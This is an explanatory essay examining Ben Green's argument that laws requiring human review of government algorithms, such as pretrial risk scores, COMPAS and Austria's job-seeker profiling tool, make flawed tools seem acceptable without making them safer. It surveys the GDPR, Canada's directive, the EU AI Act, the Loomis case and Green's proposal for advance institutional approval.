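# Do Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Legitimize Flawed Government Algorithms?

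## Government algorithms and the laws that require a human decision-maker

Government agencies in many countries use algorithms to help make decisions about individuals. A judge may use a score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and a welfare office may use one to choose which claims to check. These algorithms are formulas or sets of rules, often derived from past records, that turn data about a person into a number, a category or a recommendation. Many laws and official policies allow such algorithms only if a human reviews their output or makes the final decision. These laws and policies, called oversight mandates here, have become a central part of efforts to regulate government algorithms.

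Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that reviewers cannot provide the oversight that the law requires. He concluded that these requirements therefore legitimize faulty algorithms by making them seem acceptable to the public, courts and lawmakers without making them safer. Whether he is right depends partly on how judges, caseworkers and police officers respond to a computer's advice, and partly on what the requirements are, which varies considerably between laws.

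### A risk score in the courtroom

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which is an algorithm's estimate, based on past data, of how likely a given outcome is, such as the defendant missing a court date. One algorithm that produces these scores is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and the New Jersey courts adopted in 2017.

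The PSA can be calculated by hand. It uses nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge and record, each worth a fixed number of points. Four of the nine count toward the risk of missing court. For example, a defendant who already had another charge pending (one point), has an earlier conviction (one point) and missed one hearing in the past two years (two points) gets four of a possible seven points. The tool converts that total to a score between one and six. Separate sums produce a score for the risk of a new arrest and a warning flag for violence. Many courts then look up the scores in a local table that gives a recommendation, such as release with regular check-ins. The judge reads the scores and any recommendation, hears from the lawyers and decides.

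Suppose the defendant missed that hearing because he was in the hospital. He still gets the same two points, because the score describes people with records like his and the formula doesn't account for the reasons behind entries in a record. A judge who learns about the hospital can release him on easier terms than the table recommends. A decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation is called an override.

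Two other American tools come up often in the debate. COMPAS, made by Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years, and judges have used it in both pretrial release and sentencing decisions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, used in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh, estimates the likelihood that authorities will remove a child from home within two years because of abuse or neglect. Child welfare staff see that estimate when they choose which reports to investigate. In all these cases, an official formally makes the decision.

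### Consistent rules and individual judgment

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term street-level bureaucrats for officials who apply public policy to particular people, such as judges, police officers, teachers and social workers. He saw a paradox in their work, because they must treat everyone alike by following rules set in advance, but must also respond to each person's circumstances, which takes discretion. More rule-following generally means less discretion, and Green accepts the view that no balance between them is objectively correct.

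The case for rules rests largely on distrust of discretion, which makes a person's fate depend on the judgment and morals of whichever official handles the case. Most of these officials are unelected, and two judges may treat defendants with identical records quite differently. Rules make outcomes predictable and leave less room for prejudice. The case for discretion is that public policies tend to have vague and conflicting goals, and no rule-writer can foresee every situation. Many people also believe the state should consider their individual circumstances before it takes away their liberty or income.

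Algorithms follow fixed rules, so the same inputs give the same output whichever official is on duty. Green cites research in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, and agencies also hope to save money. But he objects that tools used in courts, schools, policing and welfare have had high error rates, and that many have been biased against women, minorities or people with low incomes. He also objects that even an accurate algorithm applies a predetermined rule to cases its designers never imagined. People often get no notice that an algorithm was involved, and no real chance to inspect or challenge its output. Some have protested in the streets with signs reading "Families over Algorithms."

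A better formula might answer the first objection, but it would do little about the second, since any formula leaves something out. A human reviewer is appealing because they seem to answer both, by catching the algorithm's mistakes and supplying the context it lacks. The government keeps the algorithm's accuracy and consistency while citizens still have an official who can listen to them. Agencies can also accept this arrangement easily because in courts and child welfare offices, an official usually had the final say already.

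Human oversight involves a tradeoff in principle, because every override gives up some consistency in exchange for attention to the individual. Defendants get little individual judgment if judges seldom depart from the algorithm's score, but when departures are common, outcomes again depend on which judge a defendant draws. Human reviewers can therefore provide both consistency and individual attention only by overriding the score in the right cases, which they may or may not be able to do.

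### What counts as human oversight

Green uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean "human judgment at the moment an algorithm renders a specific prediction or decision." A judge reading a PSA score is exercising human oversight in this sense, but a legislature debating whether courts should use the PSA at all is not, nor is a public task force studying the tool. Green accepts that people should be able to govern algorithms, but objects to laws that rely on a person at the end of the process, looking at one case at a time.

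Much of the doubt about the human decision-maker comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. Psychologists divide it into two kinds of error, and experts are prone to both. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a welfare caseworker might overlook an obviously forged pay slip because the fraud-detection software did not flag the file. In a commission error, someone follows the system's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. The caseworker might stop a family's payments because of a flag, even though papers in the same file prove the claim is sound.

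Human review can fail through automation bias, but it can also fail when a judge distrusts an algorithm's score and ignores it even when it is right. A law that guards against rubber-stamping does not address this second error.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

To find out what governments ask of reviewers, Green collected 41 documents that discussed human use or oversight of an algorithm: 23 pieces of passed or proposed legislation, eight pieces of guidance from government or government-appointed bodies, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial American cases, criminal justice risk scores and the Allegheny tool. He found them by searching for recent laws on AI and privacy, following up academic articles and news stories, and going through what the vendors and managers of the American tools had published.

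He sorted them by inductive coding, drawing the categories from the documents instead of fixing them in advance. For each document, he recorded what it emphasized as the central principle of human oversight and any mechanism it proposed. The texts borrow heavily from one another, so a recurring word or phrase distinguished each group. He ended up with three groups, which he ranked by how much they demand.

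The largest and least demanding group consists of 20 passed or proposed laws that restrict solely automated decisions, meaning those with no human involvement, or none that counts under the law. The model is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" when the decision seriously affects them. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa have similar default prohibitions. Brazil, Uganda and others allow solely automated decisions but give the people affected some protections. The most common protection is a right to have a human review the decision afterward, which Green found stated explicitly in twelve of the laws.

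Another 14 documents stress human discretion. They include one binding rule, three guidance documents, and the ten documents on the American tools. They mostly offer reassurance that people remain in charge. Arnold Ventures says, "Judges are not required to follow the PSA." Allegheny County's human services department wrote that "supervisors have full discretion over call screening decisions." The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed COMPAS in sentencing, wanted judges to "exercise discretion when assessing a COMPAS risk score with respect to each individual defendant."

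The remaining seven documents, two laws and five pieces of guidance, call for "meaningful" human input. One of the laws, from Washington State, lets agencies use facial recognition in some circumstances but requires that high-impact decisions "are subject to meaningful human review." None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green found three recurring elements: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm's output.

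The survey shows the range of legal ideas better than it shows how common each one is. One person chose and sorted the documents. Ten of the 14 in the discretion group are there because Green looked for material on tools that were already notorious. Nine of the 20 laws in the largest group are national measures that implement the GDPR, in eight EU member states and the United Kingdom, so the 20 represent far fewer than 20 independent decisions. The sorting also doesn't show how any of these rules works in practice. It does establish that "a human must be involved" can mean at least three different things. Three rules, one close to each type, show how much the types differ and where the law stands in December 2026.

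### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 covers decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect that person in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a benefit. It is worded as a right, but *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that many scholars read it as a prohibition with exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in December 2023. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes the decision and provides suitable safeguards. The third is usually the relevant one for government agencies. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A separate EU directive places similar restrictions on police and other criminal law enforcement bodies.

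Whether Article 22 applies then depends almost entirely on the word "solely." LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's public-sector technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, breaks the process into three stages: processing personal data, using it to profile someone, and making a decision. A risk score belongs to the second stage. If an official makes the decision, it is arguably not solely automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. The regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding, supports a literal reading because it explains the term as "without any human intervention." On that reading, a single click by a clerk would take a decision outside the rule.

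In practice, much automated decision-making only supplements human judgment, and *The European Union general data protection regulation* concludes that such systems appear to escape the prohibition. An earlier EU privacy directive had a similar provision, but hardly anyone applied it.

Regulators have tried to close the gap by interpretation. The Article 29 Working Party, which then brought together Europe's data protection authorities, advised that human involvement counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture." Britain's Information Commissioner likewise advised that merely rubber-stamping a decision does not count. The Court of Justice went further in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract. That reasoning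 could also apply to some government risk scores, though the case concerned a private company.

The guidance has since become more demanding. In July 2025 the Dutch privacy regulator issued a framework under which human assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only the algorithm's inputs (Digital Policy Alert, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Two months later the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the EU's own institutions, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The mistaken assumptions it lists include the belief that a system with a human supervisor involves no automated decision-making. A follow-up checklist (EDPS, 2026) warns that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on its design and on how organizations implement it. The United Kingdom, meanwhile, now permits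 most solely automated decisions by default, subject to safeguards (*Unequal Uncertainty*, 2025).

### Canada's rule on final decisions

Canada's federal government regulates both partial and full automation through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is an instruction to departments and not an act of parliament. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, and to systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020. It applies even when the software only gives an officer a score or a summary and the officer decides. A Canadian department therefore cannot avoid the rules by putting a person at the end of the process, as an agency could under a literal reading of Article 22.

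The required human role depends on the stakes. Departments complete an impact assessment that places each system on one of four levels. Level III decisions have high impacts that can be hard to reverse, and Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. For both levels, the 2023 text of the directive requires "specific human intervention points during the decision-making process" and specifies that the final decision "must be made by a human." At Levels I and II, the software may decide without direct human involvement.

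The 2023 wording did not specify what the human should do at those intervention points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) set out a fuller draft for the revision that followed in June 2025. The draft kept the final-decision rule for the two upper levels and called for "clearly defined human involvement" during the process. Officials would check the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. At the two lower levels, humans would take part in quality assurance and could also override the system. Under the October 2025 edition of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the required extent of human involvement still increases with the impact level.

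### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed of the three rules does not yet apply. The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One list of these, in Annex III, covers sensitive uses, including many by governments in public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Another, in Annex I, covers products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

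Article 14, in the 2024 text, mainly requires the provider, who builds the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires the agency using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

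Article 14 requires much more than a human's presence. Unlike Canada's directive at its upper levels, however, it does not require a human to make each decision. Providers must make effective oversight possible, but the article sets no standard for results, such as how many of the system's errors an overseer must catch.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on the ground that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. They will now apply to Annex III uses from December 2, 2027 and to Annex I products from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a high-risk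 scoring system in 2027, before December 2, could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without significantly changing its design before Article 14 applies.

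## The argument that human review fails and makes flawed algorithms acceptable

Green's case against oversight mandates mixes claims about how reviewers behave with claims about how the public and institutions react to a legal safeguard. He doesn't number his steps, but in order they run roughly as follows:

1. Many government algorithms are inaccurate, biased or too rigid for the decisions they inform.
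2. Oversight mandates permit these algorithms on the expectation that a reviewer will correct the errors and supply the missing context.
3. Reviewers cannot reliably do either.
4. The mandates therefore leave the harms largely in place.
5. Lawmakers, courts and the public believe that review works, so they accept algorithms they would otherwise question or reject.
6. When an algorithm does harm, the mandate directs blame at the front-line reviewer and away from the agency leaders and vendors responsible for the system.
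7. A safeguard that makes harmful tools acceptable without making them safer should not be the main way to regulate them.

Steps 1, 3, 5 and 6 are empirical claims. Step 2 is an interpretation of legal texts, supported by Green's survey of 41 policies. Step 4 follows if the reviewer is the main protection, and step 7 is a judgment about what regulation is for. Green says these policies have two flaws. The first is that human review fails, which he supports with a large body of research. The second is that the policies create false security and misplace blame, which he supports mostly with examples. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

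### Why reviewers fall short under each kind of mandate

Laws that restrict solely automated decisions are the easiest to criticize. They change nothing in many of the cases that have caused the most public anger, because officials in courts and child welfare offices already had the final say. Elsewhere, the word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to add a person who does very little. Green notes that Canada's privacy commissioner stopped calling for a similar rule because of this loophole.

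Some of these laws also let people ask for a human review after an automated decision. The person must know about the right, have the means to use it and wait for an answer, perhaps without benefits in the meantime. Article 22 of the GDPR, reproduced in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a note on the SCHUFA credit-scoring ruling, itself guarantees human intervention only when a decision rests on a contract or on consent, and not under the exception that government agencies usually rely on. Green's more basic objection is that later reviewers, like earlier ones, must judge whether the algorithm was right, and people do this badly.

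That is also his objection to policies that rely on discretion. In experiments he cites, participants discounted accurate recommendations and followed inaccurate ones. Algorithmic advice could make their predictions more accurate overall, but they typically departed from it at the wrong times, and some showed racial bias in how they used it. In his examples from practice, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate, while American judges often override risk scores, typically to detain people whom the tool would release. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical might help with the police but make things worse with the judges. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence from a study which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

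Requirements for "meaningful" review are meant to fix both problems. Green accepts that leaving the word undefined can be sensible when much depends on context, but he argues that the elements the documents do mention either don't improve decisions or are very hard to achieve. One is the authority to disagree with the algorithm, which reviewers in most high-stakes settings already have. Helping reviewers understand the algorithm may not improve their decisions. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more even when they were wrong, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. Reviewers asked to weigh all the relevant information are still prone to automation bias, which has persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Experiments with judges, law students and laypeople also suggest that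 a risk score leads people to give risk more weight relative to everything else, so a judge who reads the whole file can still give risk too much weight.

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Green sees these findings as part of a general problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. An organization automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, at least in some respects, and then asks the same staff to monitor the machine. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task." For example, a judge needs a better estimate than the formula's to tell whether a risk score is too high, but the court adopted the formula because judges' estimates were less accurate. Green concludes that checking a prediction is harder than making one. Automation can also erode the skills that checking requires, because people do less of the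 work themselves.

Bainbridge's irony applies less when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks. A judge who learns that a defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay only has to recognize that one entry in the record is misleading, which is easier than out-predicting the algorithm across thousands of cases. The irony is therefore a stronger objection to the hope that reviewers will detect general inaccuracy or bias than to the hope that they will add context. Green's case against the second hope depends on the evidence that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm highlights, and the size of that effect could vary widely between offices.

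### When an algorithm needs many overrides

Vendors and agencies often cite overrides as proof that people remain in charge. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quoted that figure in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Some European guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated.

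Green asks why anyone would want frequent overrides and considers two possible reasons. If the algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, the agency should improve it or stop using it. If it ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should add the missing factor or, if that isn't feasible, stop using the algorithm. He thinks overrides look like quality control but don't fix the underlying defect.

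This argument is partly right but goes too far. Suppose a tool gets 10 of every 100 cases wrong. One reviewer corrects six of those errors but also overrides 10 sound recommendations, so 14 cases are decided wrongly. Another corrects the same six and overrides only two sound recommendations, so six cases are decided wrongly. The first reviewer overrides the tool twice as often as the second but makes the results worse than the tool's own, so a high override rate is no evidence of good oversight, as Green says. But the second reviewer improves the results, and the agency may have no way to get the same improvement by fixing the formula. If the errors come from unusual events like the hospital stay, nobody can list them all in advance. The agency has to choose between repairing the algorithm and dropping it only if most reviewers resemble the first one, so the dilemma depends on the evidence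 that people override badly.

### *State v. Loomis*

Green's most detailed legal example is the case of Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Loomis denied involvement in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to take them into account.

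The report prepared for sentencing included COMPAS scores that placed Loomis at high risk on all three scales, along with a warning that such scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing a sentence. The judge told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

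Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe kept the formula secret, so he could not check how it had weighed his record. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took gender into account. In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected these arguments and upheld his sentence, but it limited how judges may use the tool. They may treat a score as a relevant factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, or setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely. They must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed."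 Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must list five cautions, including that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk.

Green calls this reasoning circular. As he reads it, the court wanted judges to use risk scores only if the scores did not change their decisions, and a score that can't change any decision isn't worth having.

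The rule itself can be defended against that charge. In a burglary case, for example, the defendant's record might justify either a short prison term or probation, and a low score might persuade the judge to choose probation. The score would have changed the outcome, but the other factors would still support the sentence on their own, because they would have supported either one. The judgment has to be read in some such way, since a score that never changed a decision could never help divert anyone from prison. But diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to imprison them, and the court didn't explain how a judge can use a score for the first and not the second. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack found the wording loose enough to write a separate opinion, in which she insisted that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

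Green's charge fits the court's treatment of Loomis himself much better. At a later hearing, the sentencing judge explained that the scores had only reinforced other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without them. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and found that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight." Loomis's lawyer made the decision easier by conceding that he would not have challenged the same sentence if COMPAS had never come up. The court therefore never had to say what should happen when a score changes the sentence, which is the only situation in which the tool matters. It also relied on the judge's own account, which is a weak test. A judge whose sentence is being challenged has a reason to say that the disputed evidence made no difference, and even a sincere judge may be wrong, because people often don't notice an algorithm's influence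 on them.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. This helps Green's case, although his article doesn't mention it. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers, and the court turned down Northpointe's request to file a brief about it. The court thus expected trial judges, guided by a list of cautions, to weigh a tool that it could not assess itself. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. Green thinks the court should have considered whether COMPAS was good enough, and whether any algorithm should affect a sentence, before letting judges see the scores.

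People could take different messages from the ruling. The subtitle of the Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), refers to the required warning. The vendor's account, equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, has the heading "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing," although it also quotes the court's condition that judges observe the limitations. The vendor was using a ruling that rests on judicial discretion to promote its product, which is the kind of legitimation Green has in mind. It is unclear whether the heading persuaded any buyers, and Wisconsin's corrections department had already chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012.

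### Credit for the algorithm and blame for the operator

The second flaw Green describes involves responsibility as well as false security. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff, then answer critics by pointing out that the staff have the final say. The employee who could have disagreed with the algorithm is blamed for its failures, while the agency's leaders and vendors take credit for its successes.

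The Austrian Public Employment Service (AMS) made both claims about a tool it announced in 2018. The tool sorted job seekers into three groups using records such as their age, gender, education, health and work history. Group A had more than a 66 percent chance of finding at least three months' work within seven months. Group C had less than a 25 percent chance of finding six months' work within two years, and everyone else went into group B. The AMS planned to concentrate its support on group B because, in its experience, expensive programs did little for the other two. In an illustrative model the developer published, being a woman lowered the score, and caring duties counted only for women.

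*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) analyzes eight central documents about the plan. The AMS told Austria's equal treatment ombud that it aimed for "the highest objectivity possible," and one argument for the tool was that caseworkers judged clients more pessimistically than the software did. But the president of the AMS also acknowledged weaknesses that caseworkers should correct, and the developer described the output as a "second opinion." Caseworkers would have to allow for qualities the model left out, such as motivation, and explain to clients both the classification and any departure from it, even though the AMS expected the process to become more efficient. They would also have no way of knowing when a prediction was wrong. Because the study covers plans and public statements from before the national launch, it shows how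 the AMS assigned responsibility in advance, but not who was blamed for bad decisions.

Green's 2022 article describes the tool as in use, but Austria's data protection authority had banned it in August 2020, before the national launch. The authority objected that the tool lacked a proper legal basis and made automated decisions that Article 22 restricts. It conceded that internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court. But it argued that the guidelines were not binding and that some decisions might still rest on the profile alone. So a restriction on solely automated decisions, which Green considers the weakest type of mandate, gave the authority one of its grounds for banning the tool.

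On September 1, 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that the court found advisers had a substantive role. They interviewed each job seeker before assessing them, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS had trained them to look for factors the algorithm missed, and it tracked their changes so that managers could step in if they accepted the algorithm's results too readily. The regulator had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no indication that advisers would treat the result as decisive despite clear guidelines and controls. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an EU agency's record of the case, also attributes the outcome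 to human oversight.

This is close to what Green would predict. The court set aside evidence about how people usually behave because the agency had good rules for its staff, although the monitoring makes this more than blind trust. The ruling did not bring the system back into use. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reported that the AMS had been forced to delete the system and its data in 2020, losing nearly all of an investment of about 2.5 million euros, and that its head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out a revival.

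In Detroit, the blame fell on particular officers. Green recounts how police arrested a Black man solely because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him, the first known arrest of its kind in the United States. All three companies behind the system blamed its users. The following year, the police chief said on *60 Minutes* that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed a sloppy investigation, for which the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. By Green's account, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the department used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. Green accepts that the officers could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had introduced an unreliable tool despite many residents' opposition.

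The Detroit case is good evidence that leaders can defend an algorithm by blaming its operators. It is much weaker evidence against human review mandates, because Green doesn't identify one that the chief relied on. As long as officers make the arrests, a chief can blame them, whether or not a law requires them to check the software's output.

### Perfect review of an unjust algorithm

Green also argues that mandates would do harm even if every reviewer were excellent. Police officers who rejected every false facial recognition match and acted on every true one would never arrest the wrong person, but they could still track people around a city. Anyone who regards that surveillance as a violation of rights may think greater accuracy makes it worse. Green makes the same argument about pretrial risk scores and predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will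 be involved. He adds that good review would make these systems harder to oppose, because an agency could answer its critics by pointing to effective quality control.

This argument requires only three claims: some uses of algorithms are unjust even when their outputs are correct, a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't decide whether the program should exist, and visible quality control improves a program's standing. None of these depends on reviewers failing. If researchers found that trained reviewers catch 95 percent of an algorithm's errors, they would refute the claim that people can't do the job, but not this argument. Its claim about public standing would, if anything, become more plausible.

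The Austrian tool is an example that doesn't depend on any view about rights. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that employment programs work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium prospects. Moving resources from the first group to the second, as the AMS proposed, would therefore not bring the expected efficiency gains. Even a caseworker who put every client in the correct group would have been carrying out a mistaken policy.

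However, the argument can only persuade people who already think a particular use is wrong. Someone who supports accurate facial recognition will see good review as a reason to allow it, and will think the resulting legitimacy is deserved. The same reasoning applies to almost any effective safeguard. A rigorous accuracy test could also make an unjust program harder to oppose, but that is not a good reason to avoid testing. Green's remedy for facial recognition is an outright ban, and what he says about perfect review supports bans better than it supports the view that human review itself does harm.

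### From failed review to wider use

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from "review often fails" to "the mandate causes governments to adopt algorithms they would otherwise reject." The mandate caused adoption only if governments would have done without the algorithm in its absence. A legislature that gave up on human review might have banned the tool, but it might also have allowed it with no review or required accuracy tests instead. Green doesn't compare similar places with and without mandates, or follow a legislature as it makes the choice. He shows that agencies, vendors and courts cite human discretion when they defend algorithms, which is evidence that they expected it to be persuasive, but much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

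One of Green's objections to restrictions on solely automated decisions makes this step harder to defend. If those laws change nothing in courts and child welfare offices, they can't easily be the reason those institutions adopted their tools. Green could reply that the reassurance comes from officials' discretion, whatever the law requires, but then repealing the law would leave the reassurance in place. *Loomis* is a stronger example, because the court approved COMPAS on conditions about how judges use the scores. Without those conditions, it might have kept the tool out of sentencing. But Wisconsin judges were already using COMPAS, so the court was deciding whether they could continue.

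An unreliable reviewer can still prevent some harm, for example by catching a third of an algorithm's errors while adding few new ones. Whether a review mandate is worthwhile then depends on how much it also increases use of the algorithm. Suppose a tool would make 90 wrongful decisions a year in one agency without review, and review cuts the number to 60. If a second, similar agency adopts the tool only because the mandate makes it seem safe, the total rises to 120, leaving aside the mistakes that officials there would have made on their own. If the second agency would have adopted it anyway, the mandate reduces the total from 180 to 120.

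## The proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before using it

If oversight mandates do harm by making bad tools easier to adopt, an obvious remedy is a stricter check before adoption. Green proposes one that he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to write a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can work with it as planned. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved the report. Human review would still be allowed, but the agency would need evidence that such review works.

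### Deciding whether an algorithm belongs in the decision

The agency first checks for red lines, meaning uses that no amount of accuracy or review could make acceptable. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing. The agency rejects any proposal that crosses one.

For anything else, the agency asks how much discretion the decision needs. Green thinks machine learning, in which software derives its formula from past data, may suit pure prediction problems but not decisions that balance a prediction against other factors. By that test, a pretrial release decision needs a lot of discretion because the judge weighs the chance that the defendant will miss a hearing against the defendant's liberty.

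The agency also assesses how trustworthy the algorithm is, regardless of whether staff trust it. Rigorous tests on the specific task must show that its predictions are accurate and fair. The agency must be able to measure the predicted outcome properly, and outsiders must be able to inspect the code, training data and development history. COMPAS would fail the inspection requirement because its vendor kept the formula secret. The tests should be more demanding when the stakes are higher.

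Green combines the answers in a two-by-two table. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should decide alone or nearly so. A person might supervise it, but too much human involvement could make the results worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the other two cases, either the algorithm is trustworthy but the decision needs a lot of discretion, or the algorithm is untrustworthy but the decision needs little. In both, people should make the decision mostly or entirely themselves, and should use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps. Green regards the four cases as the extremes of a spectrum, since many real cases fall between them.

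The table is more permissive than an oversight mandate in that it allows some decisions with almost no human involvement, but it is stricter for most of the tools in this debate. Pretrial risk scores would at best fall in the box for trustworthy algorithms and high-discretion decisions, where the default is not to use the algorithm.

### Testing staff and algorithm together

An accurate algorithm can still lead to bad decisions if people use it badly. Green therefore wants experiments on how people and the algorithm perform together before an agency adopts it, unless the agency plans to let the algorithm act alone.

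Developers would first run experiments with laypeople, whom they can recruit quickly and cheaply through online platforms, to find where people go wrong and try out remedies. The agency and developers would then test the most promising designs on practitioners, such as caseworkers or judges, still in a laboratory setting. The agency could go ahead only if the results suggested both that the algorithm would improve people's decisions and that staff could oversee it as expected. The standard for improvement depends on the setting, though Green mentions accuracy and fairness as common ones.

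Laboratory experiments leave out much of what affects real decisions. For example, a judge in an experiment doesn't have to worry about press coverage if a defendant she releases commits a murder. Green would therefore also require the report to include a plan for monitoring the algorithm in use, for instance by tracking whether overrides differ by race. He cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms has shifted over time and that practitioners' responses depend on how their office implements the algorithm. The sequence is a little awkward, however, because the most informative test would be a trial in a working office, and Green's process goes straight from the laboratory to adoption. An agency would probably need permission for a limited pilot in between.

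### Approval by the public or its representatives

The agency then publishes its report. For cities, Green's model is ordinances like the one Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018 for surveillance technology. Under it, a department reports to the city council, which votes after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like notice-and-comment, the procedure American agencies use to make regulations. An agency announces a proposed rule, invites public comments and explains how the final rule responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency did respond.

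A city council can refuse to approve an algorithm. In a notice-and-comment process, the agency itself makes the final decision, so the public can comment and receive an explanation but has no veto. Green describes both as forms of review and approval, but only the council's vote clearly counts as approval.

Green's argument about legitimacy applies even to a real vote. If a reviewer's signature can make a bad algorithm look acceptable, a council's approval can do so more effectively, especially if the members didn't understand the evidence. Voters may also be happy to approve a tool whose mistakes fall on other people, such as welfare claimants, who are a minority almost everywhere.

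### Who has to prove what

Many oversight mandates let an agency adopt an algorithm without showing that its human reviewers will catch any errors. Green proposes that lawmakers instead presume human review is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise," and require the agency to supply the proof.

The choice of presumption matters most when nobody knows whether human review works, as is usual with a new tool in a particular office. Missing evidence favors adoption if the law presumes that review works, but keeps the algorithm out if the law presumes, as Green proposes, that it doesn't. One argument for Green's presumption is that past research gives reason to doubt human review. Another, which doesn't depend on that research, is that the agency controls the data, staff and timetable, so it can run a trial before launch. A claimant who loses a benefit sees only one case and can hardly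 show that caseworkers miss most of the software's errors.

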